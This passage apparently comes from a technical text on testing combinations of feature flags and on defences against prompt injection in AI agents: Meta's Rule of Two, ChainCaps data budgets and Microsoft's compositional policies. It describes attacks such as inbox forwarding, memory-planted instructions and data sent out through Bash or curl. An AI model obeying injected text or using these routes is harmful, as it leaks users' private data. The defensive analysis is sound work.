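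Once the team knows that two groups of four flags are linked, it has to treat them as one group of eight, which needs 256 runs instead of 16. If further links connect all five groups, the number of runs returns to 1,048,576. The team can avoid most of the increase if it knows exactly which flags are involved. For example, if only one flag in group 1 affects group 2, 32 runs are enough to cover every combination of that flag and the four flags in group 2.

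The saving therefore depends on evidence that the groups are separate. The clusters in Microsoft Office's logs are weak evidence, because the method that found them detects only control dependencies. The evidence would be better if the groups ran as separate programs, with separate files and no messages between them. Testers can also repeat the 16 runs in a new random order. If a group passes in one state and later fails in the same state, either the test is unreliable or something outside the group affects the result.

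An agent's tools are hard to separate because their results usually end up in the same text, which the model reads as a whole. *Twin Agent* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two agents. One reads untrusted material such as web pages and can send only limited hints to the other, which performs the sensitive actions. The hints still link the two agents, so an evaluator would have to test what an attacker can do through them.

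### Rules between flags

A developer who knows that two flags conflict can declare a rule that forbids them from being on together. Another kind of rule declares that one flag requires another. Either rule removes one of the pair's four states and a quarter of all configurations, so a few rules leave most of the configurations in place:

| Rules for 20 two-way flags | Configurations left |
|---|---|
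| None | 1,048,576 |
| One flag requires another | 786,432 |
| Ten separate pairs, with at most one flag on in each | 59,049 |
| Five groups of four, with at most one flag on in each | 3,125 |
| At most one flag on altogether | 21 |

Rules mainly help by keeping users out of combinations known to be bad. According to Hoyos and colleagues, for example, Facebook ran hundreds of tests a day in 2012 and used its flag system, Gatekeeper, to keep them from colliding.

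A flag system can enforce such rules by checking each change before saving it, but it also has to handle emergencies. Suppose image previews require the new search, and the new search starts crashing. If the system blocks the operator from turning off the new search while previews are on, it delays the response to the outage. Turning off both flags together is quicker and produces a configuration the team can test in advance. The system has to apply both changes at once on every machine, or some users will briefly have the forbidden combination.

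Doshi and colleagues propose rules for the order of an agent's tool calls and for the movement of data between them. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it outright, or allow it only if the user confirms. For example, their calendar agent must e-mail every participant after it moves a meeting, but must not include private details of other appointments. In a small formal model without the rules, a checking program quickly found ways to leak data. With the rules added, it found none within a fixed number of steps. The rules work only if every tool correctly labels its data as private or public, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built a system that enforces the rules on a real agent.

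### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31 that year, is a simpler rule. It names three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate with the outside.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

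Meta applies this to an e-mail assistant that an attacker could trick into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders. They can remove B by running it without real data, for instance in a test environment. To remove C, they can let it send messages only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

The rule forbids many tool sets without anyone having to list them. In the earlier example, four of the 12 tools supplied private data, four supplied untrusted text and four could send data out. Those tools form 4,096 sets, and the rule allows only the 721 that lack at least one of the three properties. A developer who adds a 13th tool only has to decide which properties it has.

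An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet with A and C, then loses the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. It must not switch back, because the text that the model has read may still contain an attacker's instructions.

Simon Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, welcomed it in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's third property also includes other harmful actions, such as deleting files. Willison saw further support for the rule in a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attackers who could adapt to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for most were originally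 reported as near zero.

Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked agents with only A and C as "safe", although an agent that reads an attacker's text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that the rule is a minimum requirement. It also pointed out that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only unimportant things, such as files in an isolated test environment. This broad scope for B answers much of the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply because the developer has to decide which systems are sensitive.

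The rule also covers only one session at a time, which leaves a gap if the agent has a lasting memory. In a session with A and B, the agent could save an attacker's instructions as a note, then read the note in a later session with B and C and send out private data. Neither session has all three properties if the developer treats memory as trusted and doesn't count saving a note as a change of state.

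Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against users who approve requests without reading them. Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent could satisfy the rule by having only B and C and still tell coworkers about a medical appointment.

### Following data from tool to tool

The Rule of Two forbids some tool sets even for tasks where they would be harmless. The alternative is to give the agent the tools and check what happens to the data. Two systems from 2026 do this by tracking where data came from and where it may go, whereas the monitor for harness updates and the checker for skills look for dangerous combinations of parts.

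Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give the example of an agent that summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public data about the industry, then e-mails the summary. Each tool call is permitted on its own. Their system gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of things the agent may still do with it:

```
salary spreadsheet     {show to user}
industry data          {show to user, send by e-mail}
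summary of both        {show to user}
```

The summary's budget allows only what both sources' budgets allow. The tool that produced the summary can narrow that budget further but can't widen it. Before the agent sends anything, the system checks the budgets of all the data that went into the message, so no sequence of tools can send data to a place that the budget of one of its sources doesn't allow, unless somebody issues a one-time exception. This takes one check per action, however many tool sets are possible.

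Nobody can tell which parts of the text in its context a model used to write a message, so ChainCaps assumes that it may have used everything. After the agent reads the salary spreadsheet, it can't e-mail even an unrelated sentence until the session restarts or someone grants an exception. ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of one set of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the budget at the start of each task lowered this to 20%.

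Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, running each three times. Without ChainCaps, 25% to 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With ChainCaps, at most 4.8% succeeded, and the models still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. In a separate exercise, attackers who adapted to the system failed in all 14 attempts. That is too few attempts to rule out a true success rate of up to about 19%, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 earlier defences.

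Someone also has to write a description of each tool that states what data it handles and what it can do with them. The quality of these descriptions had a larger effect than the choice of model:

| Tool descriptions | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| By experts | 100% | 100% |
| With a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

ChainCaps can track only data that pass through it. If an agent writes a script and runs it later, or links several commands in a shell such as Bash, data can move from a private file to the internet without ChainCaps tracking each step. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used such routes or hidden instructions. ChainCaps also can't detect information carried in a model's internal state, or a malicious tool with a false description.

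*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a system that runs one check before a session and another during it. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data are, whether it can send data out and which parts of the network it may run in. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the requested tools and keeps the strictest requirement of each kind, so adding a tool cannot loosen them.

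The system has to check all the tools together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones 1 and 2, another in 2 and 3, and a third in 1 and 3. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

The researchers applied this to 16 policies covering 32 tools. In the default mode, all the tools in a session must have the same sensitivity level. A looser mode allows different levels but keeps non-public data away from tools that can send it out.

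| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Triples blocked | Sets of any size that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95 of 120 | 535 of 560 | at most 89 of 65,535 |
| Looser | 51 of 120 | 339 of 560 | at most 4,103 of 65,535 |

The last column follows from the permitted pairs, since a set that contains a blocked pair can't pass. In the default mode, an evaluator would need about 267,000 trials to test every remaining set, at 3,000 trials each. However, blocking pairs severely limits what an agent can do. The e-mail policy conflicts with all 15 others, so an agent that can send e-mail can hardly do anything else. The default mode also doesn't allow Bash together with the tools for reading and editing files, which rules out an ordinary coding agent.

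These percentages measure how strict the system is for this set of policies, not how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous or how much useful work an agent could still do. Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because a company can correct a policy but can't undo a leak.

During the session, the system records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed. If an agent reads salaries that must stay inside the company and then tries to upload a file, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. The researchers demonstrated this part in only three scenarios and did not test it against attackers.

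This check also relies on correct descriptions. The researchers' policy for Bash states that it works only inside the organisation, but Bash can normally send data out with a command such as `curl`. Because the system uses a tool's policy to determine whether the tool can send data out, it would allow that command unless something else cut Bash off from the internet.
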